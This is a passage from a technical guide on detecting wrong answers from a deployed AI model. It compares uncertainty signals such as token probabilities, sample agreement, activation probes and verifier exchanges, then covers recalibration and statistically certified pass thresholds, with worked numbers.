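Standards of correctness also change. Ermilova and colleagues point out that medical treatment protocols change as evidence accumulates, so an answer that was correct last year may be wrong now. Suppose a new guideline appears, and the next audit finds 38 errors in 750 passed answers instead of 14. The assistant may have become worse, or the experts may be applying a stricter standard to answers of the same quality. To find out which, the overseer can have experts review a random sample of the old passed answers under the new guideline. If about 5%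 of those are now wrong, the increase comes from the new standard, and going back to an earlier version of the assistant would not help. The flag is over its limit in either case. The overseer can make this comparison only if they have kept the old outputs and recorded which standard the expert used for each label.

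## Choosing the signal behind the flag

Once overseers have true labels, they can use them to compare possible signals for the flag. Some signals come with each answer, while others require generating many extra answers or access to the model's internals. A good signal ranks answers well by reliability, both on the current questions and when the questions change.

Most studies report AUROC, which doesn't translate directly into a pass rate. For a rough conversion, suppose that the scores of correct answers and the scores of wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. For an assistant with 90% accuracy and a 2% limit on errors, the flag could then pass at most these shares of all answers:

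| AUROC | Highest pass rate within the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6% |
| 0.80 | 36% |
| 0.90 | 71% |
| 0.95 | 84% |

The flag in the running example corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.95. Few of the signals below reach that level.

In an invented example of how the scores work, a customer asks a bank's assistant how long they have to dispute a card payment, and the assistant replies, "You have 120 days."

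### Token probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The usual score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the *n* tokens that it wrote:

score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

Without the root, long answers would get low scores just for being long. Suppose the five tokens of the bank's answer (the full stop counts as one) have probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.60, 0.98 and 0.99. The score is 0.87. The token "120" matters most to the customer and is the only doubtful one, but the high probabilities of the other tokens raise the score. Scoring only "120 days" gives 0.77. Either score needs almost no extra computation, but the model's provider has to make the probabilities available.

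*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested several signals on nine open reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The models had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and were tested on two collections of maths problems and three of factual questions. Token probabilities were too high, and they had an average AUROC of 0.66 and an ECE of 20 percentage points. Using only the final answer's tokens made both figures worse (0.62 and 30 points), probably because the working has already settled the answer by the time the model writes it. The answer's tokens therefore have high probabilities whether or not the working was right.

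Token probabilities work better as a signal on short, direct answers than on long ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) measured entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, entropy had an AUROC of 0.94 on trivia questions but only 0.74 on long answers with many names and dates.

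Raw token probabilities aren't fitted to old data, so they can't go out of date in the way that trained or recalibrated scores can. Zollo and colleagues recalibrated them with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from raw scores to observed frequencies, using agreement between pairs of answers in place of true labels. On maths problems, this reduced the ECE from 10 points to 4.5 when the calibration and test problems came from the same collection. When they came from different collections, the ECE was 14 points, so recalibration had made the scores worse.

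### Stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model to give its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model that returns text, and adds between a few tokens and a second full response. The results are poor. Even with the best of ten prompts, Zollo and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.64 and an ECE of 27 points.

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, shows why a model's stated confidence is of little use for a flag. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved maths problems step by step, and after each step they stated their confidence that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each solution, and a human who checked 30 solutions blind agreed with it on 28. At the first error, each model's average stated confidence was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence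 fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of the errors in Llama's solutions, and at no more than 1.6% for each of the other models.

Later steps are more likely to come after an error, so a score that fell with every step would seem to detect errors. Theron therefore compared only steps at the same position in their solutions. The AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.561. The models did respond to doubt that Theron inserted. A confidence tag of 10% at the wrong step led to 4 to 23 percentage points more corrections than a tag of 95%. But doubt inserted at correct steps reduced the share of problems solved by up to 23 points, so acting on a poor signal can do harm.

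When an assistant's stated confidence barely varies, its calibration depends almost entirely on how hard the questions are. An assistant that stated 97% every time would have an ECE of 7 points at 90% accuracy and 37 points at 60%. The results from Zollo and colleagues fit this pattern, with an ECE of 14 points on maths and 40 on factual questions. A low ECE on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that stated confidence will be well calibrated on harder ones.

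A model's stated confidence may reflect something other than whether its answer is correct. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models gave an answer and a confidence level, then decided whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, while calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness. Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately, but they can't assume that a percentage from a model without this training is the probability that its answer is correct.

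### Asking whether the answer is correct

To compute P(True), the developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the token "yes". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" a probability of 0.18 for the bank's answer, the score is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18), or 0.80. This requires one short extra call and access to token probabilities.

This signal can fail completely. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) applied it to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model trained with reinforcement learning, on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. The AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. They point to evidence that reinforcement learning can damage calibration. They tested only one very small model, with a setting that makes its output unusually random, so the result doesn't show that larger models would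 fail too. They also didn't test how the AUROC changes when the questions change. Still, the result means that an overseer should measure this signal's AUROC before using it.

### Agreement among samples

A system can ask the same question several times, with some randomness, and compare the answers. Suppose that ten samples give "120 days" seven times, "90 days" twice and "60 days" once. If the assistant sends the customer one of the seven matching answers, six of the other nine agree with it, so the score is 6/9, or 0.67. With *k* samples the formula is

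score = matches among the other answers / (*k* − 1).

The score estimates how often a new sample would match the answer. Nine comparisons give only a rough estimate, since six matches are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 93%. For free text, the system also needs a rule for what counts as a match, because comparing the wording would count "120 days" and "a hundred and twenty days" as a disagreement. A common rule treats two answers as the same if a smaller language model classifies each as implying the other.

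Semantic entropy uses the same groups of equivalent answers, but measures how widely the samples are spread over them. If *pᵢ* is the share of samples in group *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, *H* is 0.80. Dividing by ln 10, the highest possible value for ten samples, gives 0.35, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.65. Sakai and colleagues add a correction for small samples, which would lower the score to 0.61. Entropy describes the whole set of answers, not the one the customer sees. If the assistant had sent "90 days", the entropy score would still be 0.65, but the agreement score would be 1/9, or 0.11.

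Agreement was the best signal for ranking answers in the tests by Zollo and colleagues. With 100 extra samples for each question, it had an average AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 9 points. It requires only text, but it takes a lot of compute. In the running example, even ten samples for each of the 12,000 weekly answers, counting the original, would mean generating 108,000 extra answers a week.

Zollo and colleagues also propose a version that needs less sampling. They sample two answers to each training question and record whether the answers match. A single match is weak evidence about one question, but among many answers with similar scores, the share that match equals their average agreement rate. This lets a small classifier learn to predict agreement from the model's internal state with only 800 sampled answers in total. In use, the system generates one answer as usual. The average AUROC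 was 0.69, or 0.71 when the classifier was trained on five answers to each question, so this version lost much of the advantage of the 100 samples.

They then changed the questions while keeping each model fixed. Eight tests moved between groups of languages (for example, from Romance languages to others), two between collections of maths problems, and six between science, trivia and general web questions. The table gives the average ECE in percentage points.

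| Signal | New languages | New maths collection | New factual collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 13.5 | 10.1 | 29.0 |
| Stated confidence | 17.5 | 13.5 | 39.8 |
| Predicted agreement | 7.6 | 9.5 | 15.7 |
| Agreement, 100 samples | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.1 |

Predicted agreement still had a lower ECE than the raw signals, but the shift affected it. Without a shift, its ECE was 4.6 points on maths and 11.9 on factual questions. Agreement from 100 samples hardly changed because it has no trained part that could become outdated, although a threshold chosen for it could still become outdated.

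Checking whether samples agree doesn't catch errors that a model makes consistently. If the bank shortened its limit to 90 days after the model's training, most samples would still give 120. Sakai and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question, divided them into 16 groups and took the most common answer in each group. On 3,933 questions, at least 12 of the 16 groups produced the same answer. The paper's accuracy figures imply that this majority answer was correct on only about 67% of these questions, so a flag that passed all of them would have an error rate of about 33%.

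### Probes on activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally while processing text. For an activation vector *h*, a linear probe computes

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w* · *h* + *b*.

The weights *w* define a direction in activation space, and the score depends on how far *h* lies along it. Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, but suppose that *h* had only three, (1.2, −0.5, 2.0), with weights of (0.8, 0.4, 0.3) and *b* = −0.4. Then *z* is 0.96 and the score is 0.72.

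To train the probe, a developer collects answers labelled correct or wrong and chooses *w* and *b* to minimise a penalty on large weights plus the average of ln(1 + e^(−*yz*)), where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) uses a simpler method, deriving its direction from the average displacement over only 50 labelled examples. Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation, but it requires labelled training data and access to the model's activations.

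The bank's answer now has scores of 0.87 from its token probabilities, 0.80 from the yes-or-no question, 0.67 from agreement and 0.72 from the probe. The overseer can't treat any of these scores as the probability that the answer is correct without checking that score's calibration against true labels.

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label each item as supported or not. Its labels agreed with a human's on 84% of 50 items, so some of the measured errors may come from the labels. For Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version that also adds small trainable weights to the model reached 0.90.

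The stronger probes found about 70% of the invented items while wrongly marking 10% of the real ones. A flag that did equally well on whole answers in the running example would pass 9,720 correct answers and 360 wrong ones, an error rate of 3.6% among the answers passed. Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for production. In a test where the system stopped answering when the probe's score rose too high, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

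The same probes did well on some new kinds of text. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on medical answers and 0.86 on maths solutions, though it had seen neither in training. Probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. Those trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained specifically for short answers, while those trained on short answers fell about 0.10 behind probes trained specifically for long ones. Developers may still be tempted to train only on short answers because they are much easier to label.

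Obeso and colleagues also tested whether a probe for one model could check text from another. They passed the text through the probe's own model and read the activations there. Across five models, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. An overseer who can't see the assistant's activations could therefore run its text through an open model and probe that model instead, though this means running a second model. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a smaller model hasn't learned some of the facts that a larger one states correctly. A probe on a small open model may therefore work poorly on text from a much more capable assistant.

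A high AUROC can also come from recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates this ability from the ability to distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same question. Early in a model's reasoning, its activations added little to predictions across questions once the predictor included question difficulty, but they still helped to distinguish two answers to the same question. This matters under shift, because a probe that mainly detects difficulty will keep flagging answers to hard questions even if the assistant starts answering those questions well.

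### Why studies of truthfulness probes disagree

Researchers disagree about whether a single direction in a model's activations separates true from false across many subjects or each task has its own. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on seven collections of questions, including trivia, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred between similar collections of factual questions but mostly failed on biology and maths. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Azizian and colleagues call such directions nearly orthogonal, although a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of only 60 degrees. In a separate test with probes that use few activations, most pairs shared less than 15% of those activations.

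Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found much better transfer between five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. The same probes did barely better than chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to match a user's stated belief. In the other, the user asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one.

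Much of the difference comes from the test tasks. Ying and colleagues used five kinds of statement, mostly short claims in a similar form, and four of the five came from the same procedure for writing matched true and false versions. Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers to tasks that differed in length, format and the reasoning required. Moving from one kind of short claim to another is a smaller shift than moving from trivia to arithmetic.

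The two studies also used activations from different layers and token positions. Azizian and colleagues report mainly on the last layer at the end of the answer, with similar results at 75% of the model's depth, while Ying and colleagues averaged over the answer's tokens at a middle layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that the choice of layer can change the conclusion. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on simple statements were almost perfect on similar statements. On negated statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes in the middle layers also worked on the negated statements.

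Two probes can use the same direction even if the cosine between their weights is low. Suppose one direction separates correct from wrong answers in every task, a second does so only in biology and a third only in arithmetic. If the task-specific directions are three times as useful in their own tasks, a biology probe might have weights of (1, 3, 0) on the three directions and an arithmetic probe (1, 0, 3). Their cosine is 0.1, although both use the shared direction. On arithmetic answers, most of the biology probe's score comes from a direction unrelated to correctness in that task, so it ranks them badly. Training a probe on both tasks would favour the shared direction.

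Ying and colleagues found evidence for this mixture of general and special directions. They almost perfectly predicted how well a probe would transfer (*R*² = 0.98) using a similarity measure that gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary a lot. This measure is in effect the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. Ordinary cosine similarity predicted transfer much less well (*R*² = 0.56), which weakens any argument based only on low cosine similarity.

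The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven tasks, it performed only slightly worse than separate probes trained for each task. When they left the target task out of training, performance fell substantially, and no combination of directions from the other six tasks matched the target's own probe. Ying and colleagues also trained their successful joint probe on examples of every kind they tested. Both results support training one probe on every kind of task the assistant receives, but neither shows that the probe will work on a kind left out of training. The maths result from Obeso and colleagues is evidence that this sometimes works, perhaps because their training data were large and varied. An overseer can't know in advance whether a probe will work on a new task.

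### A separate verifier

A verifier is a second model that assesses the first model's answer. In the simplest version, it acts as a judge and returns one verdict. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, use a longer exchange:

1. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims that can be checked separately.
2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim.
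3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again, for up to 12 rounds.
4. The answer passes only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

An exchange that ends on the verifier's *t*-th turn takes 2*t* calls. Most set-ups averaged three to six calls per question, while one that allowed repeated attempts averaged 29. The method requires only text from the two models.

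On 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier passed 77% of the answers. Of these, 84% were correct, compared with 52% of the withheld answers. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, 98% of the passed answers were correct, but only 43% of all answers passed. That is two errors in about 85 answers, a sample too small to show that the error rate is below 2%.

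Agreement did at least as well with Sonnet 4.6. All eight of its sampled answers matched on 72% of the questions, and 92% of those answers were correct. A stricter verifier, which had to make at least one challenge before accepting, passed 65% of the answers, and 90% of those were correct. It averaged six calls, compared with eight for agreement, so the exchange saved some calls but didn't produce a better signal by itself.

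The verifier's signal can reverse when the questions change. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, the same pairing of Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 produced passed answers that were correct 15% of the time and withheld answers that were correct 22% of the time. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims about which it had a little knowledge and accepted those it couldn't assess. With the stronger pairing of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed answers were correct more often overall than withheld ones (59% against 31%), but 41% of the answers passed by a flag based on this pairing would still be wrong.

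The bank question shows a limitation of such exchanges. The prover might claim that the 120 days start on the date of the payment and that no shorter limit applies to this type of card. A verifier could find a contradiction between these claims, but it would need the current rules to discover that the bank has changed its limit.

### How confidence fails as a shift grows

The tests above mostly compare one set of questions with another. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) instead increased the shift in steps, by adding five levels of simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to satellite and aerial images. Sixteen fixed image models classified the images. The confidence score was the probability the model gave its chosen class, which is similar to the probability of an answer token in a language model.

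On clean images, accuracy averaged 84%, and withholding the 10% of images with the lowest confidence raised it. This gain shrank as the images got worse and eventually disappeared. For some of the most overconfident models, withholding eventually lowered accuracy, because the models were right more often on the withheld images than on the rest.

Part of this decline is arithmetic. If every withheld image were wrong, withholding 10% would raise an accuracy of 84% by 9 points, but would raise an accuracy of 15%, the average under the heaviest cloud, by less than 2. But the ranking also became worse. A measure of its shortfall from a perfect ranking rose from 0.04 on clean images to 0.20 under heavy cloud.

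Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant, didn't help. Lehmann and colleagues fitted the constant on clean images. For the models trained on satellite and aerial images, the ECE at the middle level of cloud was 40.0 points before scaling and 40.3 after. Another type of classifier roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

Heavy cloud is a harsher change than most assistants will face, and the results may not carry over to language. But the confidence scores mostly did not fall with accuracy, and nothing in the method required them to. An overseer who expects low scores to reveal unfamiliar inputs should therefore test that assumption on deliberately difficult ones.

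### Comparing and combining the signals

The AUROC figures below come from different models and tasks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Signal | Access | Extra cost per answer | Discrimination | Under input shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none | AUROC 0.66 for reasoning models; up to 0.94 on short answers | Recalibration can make them worse |
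| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens to one response | AUROC 0.64; 0.50–0.56 for single steps | Stays high as accuracy falls |
| Probability of "yes" | Token probabilities | One short call | AUROC 0.47 in one small model | Not tested by Sakai and colleagues |
| Agreement | Text | 9 to 100 further answers | AUROC 0.84 with 100 samples | Stable across languages; misses consistent errors |
| Linear probe | Activations and labels | Almost none | AUROC about 0.85–0.95 for factual errors | Good on related tasks, sometimes near chance on new ones |
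| Verifier exchange | Text from two models | Usually 3 to 6 calls in total | 84–98% of passed answers correct on GPQA Diamond | Can reverse if the verifier lacks knowledge |

A probe is a good first choice for an assistant with a steady mix of tasks and a regular supply of labels. An overseer without labels or access to activations can start with agreement, if the cost is acceptable. Stated confidence is the easiest signal to add, but it is one of the weakest.

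Two signals can be better than one if they miss different errors. Suppose two flags each pass 90% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones, and the overseer uses only answers that pass both. If their mistakes are independent, 8,748 correct answers and 27 wrong ones pass each week, an error rate of 0.3%. If both pass the same 180 wrong answers but their mistakes on correct answers are independent, the error rate is 2.0%, slightly worse than with one flag, and the overseer also loses 972 correct answers.

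Sedoc and colleagues provide some evidence that agreement and verification miss different errors. They compared full agreement among eight samples with acceptance by the stricter verifier, using Sonnet 4.6 on the same 198 questions. Agreement alone passed 12 wrong answers, and the verifier exchange withheld its answer on eight of those questions. The exchange alone passed 13 wrong answers, and the samples disagreed on nine of those questions. On the 107 questions that passed both signals, 3.7% of answers were wrong. That is less than half the error rate of either signal alone, but it is still above a 2% limit and rests on only four errors.

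The difference may arise because agreement can miss an error that the model repeats in every sample, while a challenge to the argument may expose a faulty step. But a persuasive wrong argument may survive the challenge even when other samples reach a different answer. Probes and stated confidence also seem to carry different information. *Not One Belief* cites work by Miao and Ungar in which the direction of a probe for accuracy was nearly orthogonal to the direction behind stated confidence.

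Combining a good signal with a bad one can give a worse score than the good one alone, as happened when Sakai and colleagues multiplied an agreement-based score by the probability of "yes". A developer can instead train a small classifier to weight the signals, but it needs labels and can become outdated when the questions change. Signals from the same model also share its gaps in knowledge. If the bank's new limit is missing from the training data, the token probabilities, the samples and the probe may all support "120 days". A check against the bank's current rules would then help more than another score from the same model.

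## Setting the threshold and presenting the flag

After choosing a signal, an overseer must decide which scores pass and what to show the people who use the answers. Scores usually need recalibrating if anyone will read them as probabilities. The threshold needs separate care, because one picked from a few hundred labels can look safe by luck.

### Recalibrating the scores

To recalibrate a score, a developer uses answers with true labels to fit a map from old scores to new ones. The usual methods are temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

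Temperature scaling fits one number, the temperature *T*, and divides the model's logits by it. For a single score *s*, the logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). A score of 0.9 has a logit of 2.2, so with *T* = 2 the logit becomes 1.1 and the score drops to 0.75. A score of 0.5 has a logit of zero, so the temperature doesn't change it.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a slope *a* and an intercept *b*:

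new score = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *a* × logit + *b*.

With *b* = 0, it changes a single score in the same way as temperature scaling. The intercept *b* also lets it move all the scores up or down. In an example from *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the fitted slope was 0.25 and the intercept was −0.45, which turns a score of 0.999 into 0.78 and a score of 0.9 into 0.52.

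Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never decreases. Suppose equal numbers of labelled answers have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 50%, 70%, 60% and 90% of them, respectively, are correct. The answers scored 0.8 were correct less often than those scored 0.7, so the method pools the two groups and gives both a new score of 0.65. The new scores are 0.50, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.90.

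The best recalibration map depends on the kind of score. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), earlier research found that temperature scaling matched or beat more complex methods across many models and datasets. Temperature scaling does much worse on the confidence that language models state in words. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested eleven small models on two tasks, and Platt scaling and isotonic regression beat temperature scaling throughout. For Gemma3-1B on one task, the ECE was 69 percentage points before recalibration, 26 after temperature scaling and 3 after Platt scaling. The model was usually wrong but stated high confidence, and temperature scaling cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below 0.5.

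The evidence on whether Platt scaling or isotonic regression works better is mixed. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which also used stated confidence, found that Platt scaling had the lower ECE in all four comparisons. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most on maths questions. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), which had larger sets of labels, found the two about equally good for code revision.

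Fifty labels were enough for a substantial improvement across the maths datasets in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, though two datasets needed more before the improvement was stable. Isotonic regression is riskier with few labels because it can fit a step to a handful of answers. If the 20 highest-scoring labelled answers are all correct, the method gives every future answer in that range a score of 1, although 20 correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

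### Why recalibration leaves the ranking alone

A strictly increasing map keeps every answer's place in the ranking, so AUROC stays the same. Platt scaling is strictly increasing as long as its slope is positive. With the fit above, a threshold of 0.9 on the old scores passes the same answers as a threshold of 0.52 on the new ones.

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, but it creates ties. In the eleven-model test, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases it left only one. An overseer then has fewer thresholds to choose from, and selection among tied answers is effectively random. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, because it also creates ties.

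Temperature scaling can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence when a model chooses among more than two options. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.40, 0 and 0 on one question, and 0.61, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13 on another. The top answer to the second question has the higher score. With *T* = 2, the top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.42, so the top answer to the first question ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot describe the benefit of these ranking changes as real but small.

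### ECE and the Brier score on a small table

Suppose the overseer audits a random 800 of the 12,000 weekly answers. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the assistant gives only four different scores.

| Score | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap in points | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 397 | 3 | 99.25% | 4.25 | 3.70 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 194 | 6 | 97% | 12 | 8.70 |
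| 0.75 | 60 | 57 | 3 | 95% | 20 | 5.25 |
| 0.60 | 140 | 72 | 68 | 51.4% | 8.6 | 36.00 |

The ECE is (400 × 4.25 + 200 × 12 + 60 × 20 + 140 × 8.6)/800, or 8.1 points. For the Brier score, the squared errors in the top row add up to 397 × (1 − 0.95)² + 3 × 0.95² = 3.70. The four rows total 53.65, and dividing by 800 gives a Brier score of 0.067.

Accuracy already rises with the score, so isotonic regression would replace each score with the accuracy in its row. On these 800 answers, the ECE would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.058. Three quarters of that remaining Brier score comes from the bottom row, where 72 correct answers and 68 wrong ones share a score. Only a signal that separates the correct answers from the wrong ones could reduce that portion. The ECE of zero is optimistic because the overseer measured it on the labels used for the fit. A fair test needs other labels, and even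 then the average can look good while the scores for some groups of answers, such as complaints, are far too high.

### A threshold with a guarantee

The overseer wants at most 2% errors among the answers that pass. The same 800 labels give these results:

| Threshold | Answers passed | Wrong | Observed error | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 3 | 0.75% | 1.9% |
| 0.8 | 600 | 9 | 1.5% | 2.6% |
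| 0.7 | 660 | 12 | 1.8% | 2.9% |

All three observed rates are below 2%, but only the threshold of 0.9 has an upper bound below 2%. This bound, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the audit. If 1.9% of the answers above 0.9 were wrong, a sample of 400 would contain three errors or fewer only about 5% of the time, and less often at any higher rate. A fourth error in the sample would have raised the bound to 2.3%, and no threshold would have qualified.

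The flag in the running example uses a threshold of 0.7 and passes 82.5% of answers with an error rate of 1.8%. It may well be within the error limit, but 800 labels are too few to confirm that. With a threshold of 0.9, the overseer can use only half of the answers unchecked, or 6,000 a week instead of 9,900.

The choice of bound can also change whether a threshold passes. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets thresholds for question answering with either Clopper–Pearson or Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound that adds √(ln(1/0.05)/(2*n*)) to the observed rate. For 400 answers, Hoeffding's inequality adds 6.1 points, so the threshold of 0.9 would have a bound of 6.9% and fail. A simpler rule, which *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) uses for comparison, passes the more confident half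 of the answers. This fixes the pass rate but doesn't limit the error rate.

### Testing from the strictest threshold down

The 95% confidence level applies to a single threshold chosen before the overseer looks at the labels. Suppose an overseer tests ten candidate flags, each on its own sample, and every flag has a true error rate slightly above 2%. Each has up to a 5% chance of qualifying by luck, so the chance that at least one qualifies is up to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the overseer then picks the flag with the best result, it will be one that qualified by luck. Thresholds on a single score are tested on many of the same answers, so their results are correlated and the chance of a false pass grows more slowly, but it can still exceed 5%.

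*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of statistical tests. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that the error rate is above the 2% limit. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly 2%, and a small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis. The p-value is 4.1% for the threshold of 0.9 and 24% for 0.8.

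The simplest way to allow for several tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With three thresholds, each p-value would have to be below 1.7%, so even 0.9 would fail. Fixed sequence testing avoids this loss:

1. Before looking at the labels, the overseer lists the thresholds in order, normally from the strictest to the loosest.
2. The overseer tests the first one at the full 5% level.
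3. If it qualifies, the overseer goes on to the next.
4. At the first failure the overseer stops, and may use any threshold that qualified before it.

In the example, 0.9 qualifies and 0.8 fails, so the overseer uses 0.9 and never tests 0.7. The overseer can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This limit holds however many thresholds are in the list, even if the error rate doesn't fall steadily as the threshold rises. A poor order will, however, make the procedure stop early.

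The procedure can also fail if the first threshold is too strict. With a 2% limit, if only 100 audited answers score above 0.98 and all of them are correct, the p-value is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, and the procedure stops without certifying any threshold. The first threshold needs at least 149 audited answers above it. The overseer can use unlabelled scores to estimate how many answers will score above a threshold before seeing any verdicts. In an image-classification test with a limit of 15%, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that fewer than 25 labelled images passed.

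*COIN* (2025), a method for question answering, calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound at each threshold and picks the loosest threshold whose bound meets the limit. It relies on the error rate typically rising as the threshold gets looser. Even when the error rate does rise this way, a loose threshold can qualify by luck after a stricter one has failed, so an overseer who wants the full 95% confidence should stop at the first failure. A signal can also win by luck if an overseer tries token probabilities, agreement and a probe on the same 800 labels and certifies the best one. It is safer to choose the signal on one set of labels and certify its threshold on another.

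### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control gives a different guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a loss for each output that can only fall or stay the same as the setting becomes stricter. For a flag, the loss can be 1 if an answer passes and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Its average is the share of all answers that are both passed and wrong. With *n* labelled answers, of which *k* pass and are wrong, the method picks the loosest threshold for which

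(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ limit.

The extra 1 stands for the next answer, which might be wrong. Suppose the overseer allows 1.5% of all answers to be passed and wrong, or 180 a week. With 800 labels, the left-hand side is 4/801 = 0.5% at a threshold of 0.9, 10/801 = 1.2% at 0.8 and 13/801 = 1.6% at 0.7, so the method sets the threshold at 0.8. At a pass rate of 75%, 1.5% of all answers is 2% of the passed ones, so conformal risk control accepts a threshold that the stricter test rejected.

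It can do so because its guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over all the audits the overseer might have drawn and over the next answer. In a question-answering test with a limit of 0.30, Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 0.2996, with a standard deviation of 0.015, so the loss must have exceeded the limit in many of the splits. That may be acceptable to an overseer who sets thresholds for hundreds of similar systems, but an overseer with one system has only one audit and will probably prefer the 95% guarantee.

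The two methods also search in opposite directions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that conformal risk control can search from aggressive to conservative settings and stop at the first one that meets the limit, because the loss can only fall as settings get more conservative. The error rate among passed answers can rise as the threshold gets stricter. If a flag passes 100 answers with 2 errors, and a stricter threshold removes 50 correct answers but neither error, the rate rises from 2% to 4%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that can rise, the original conformal risk control method may exceed the limit by almost any amount. One remedy is to replace each loss with the highest value it takes at any stricter setting, but this helps only if the loss rarely rises. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability,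 meaning that one more labelled output barely changes the chosen setting.

Overseers can use such guarantees for model judges as well as for answers. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a method for deciding when to trust which judge, with a guarantee on how often the trusted verdicts agree with people.

### What the guarantees assume

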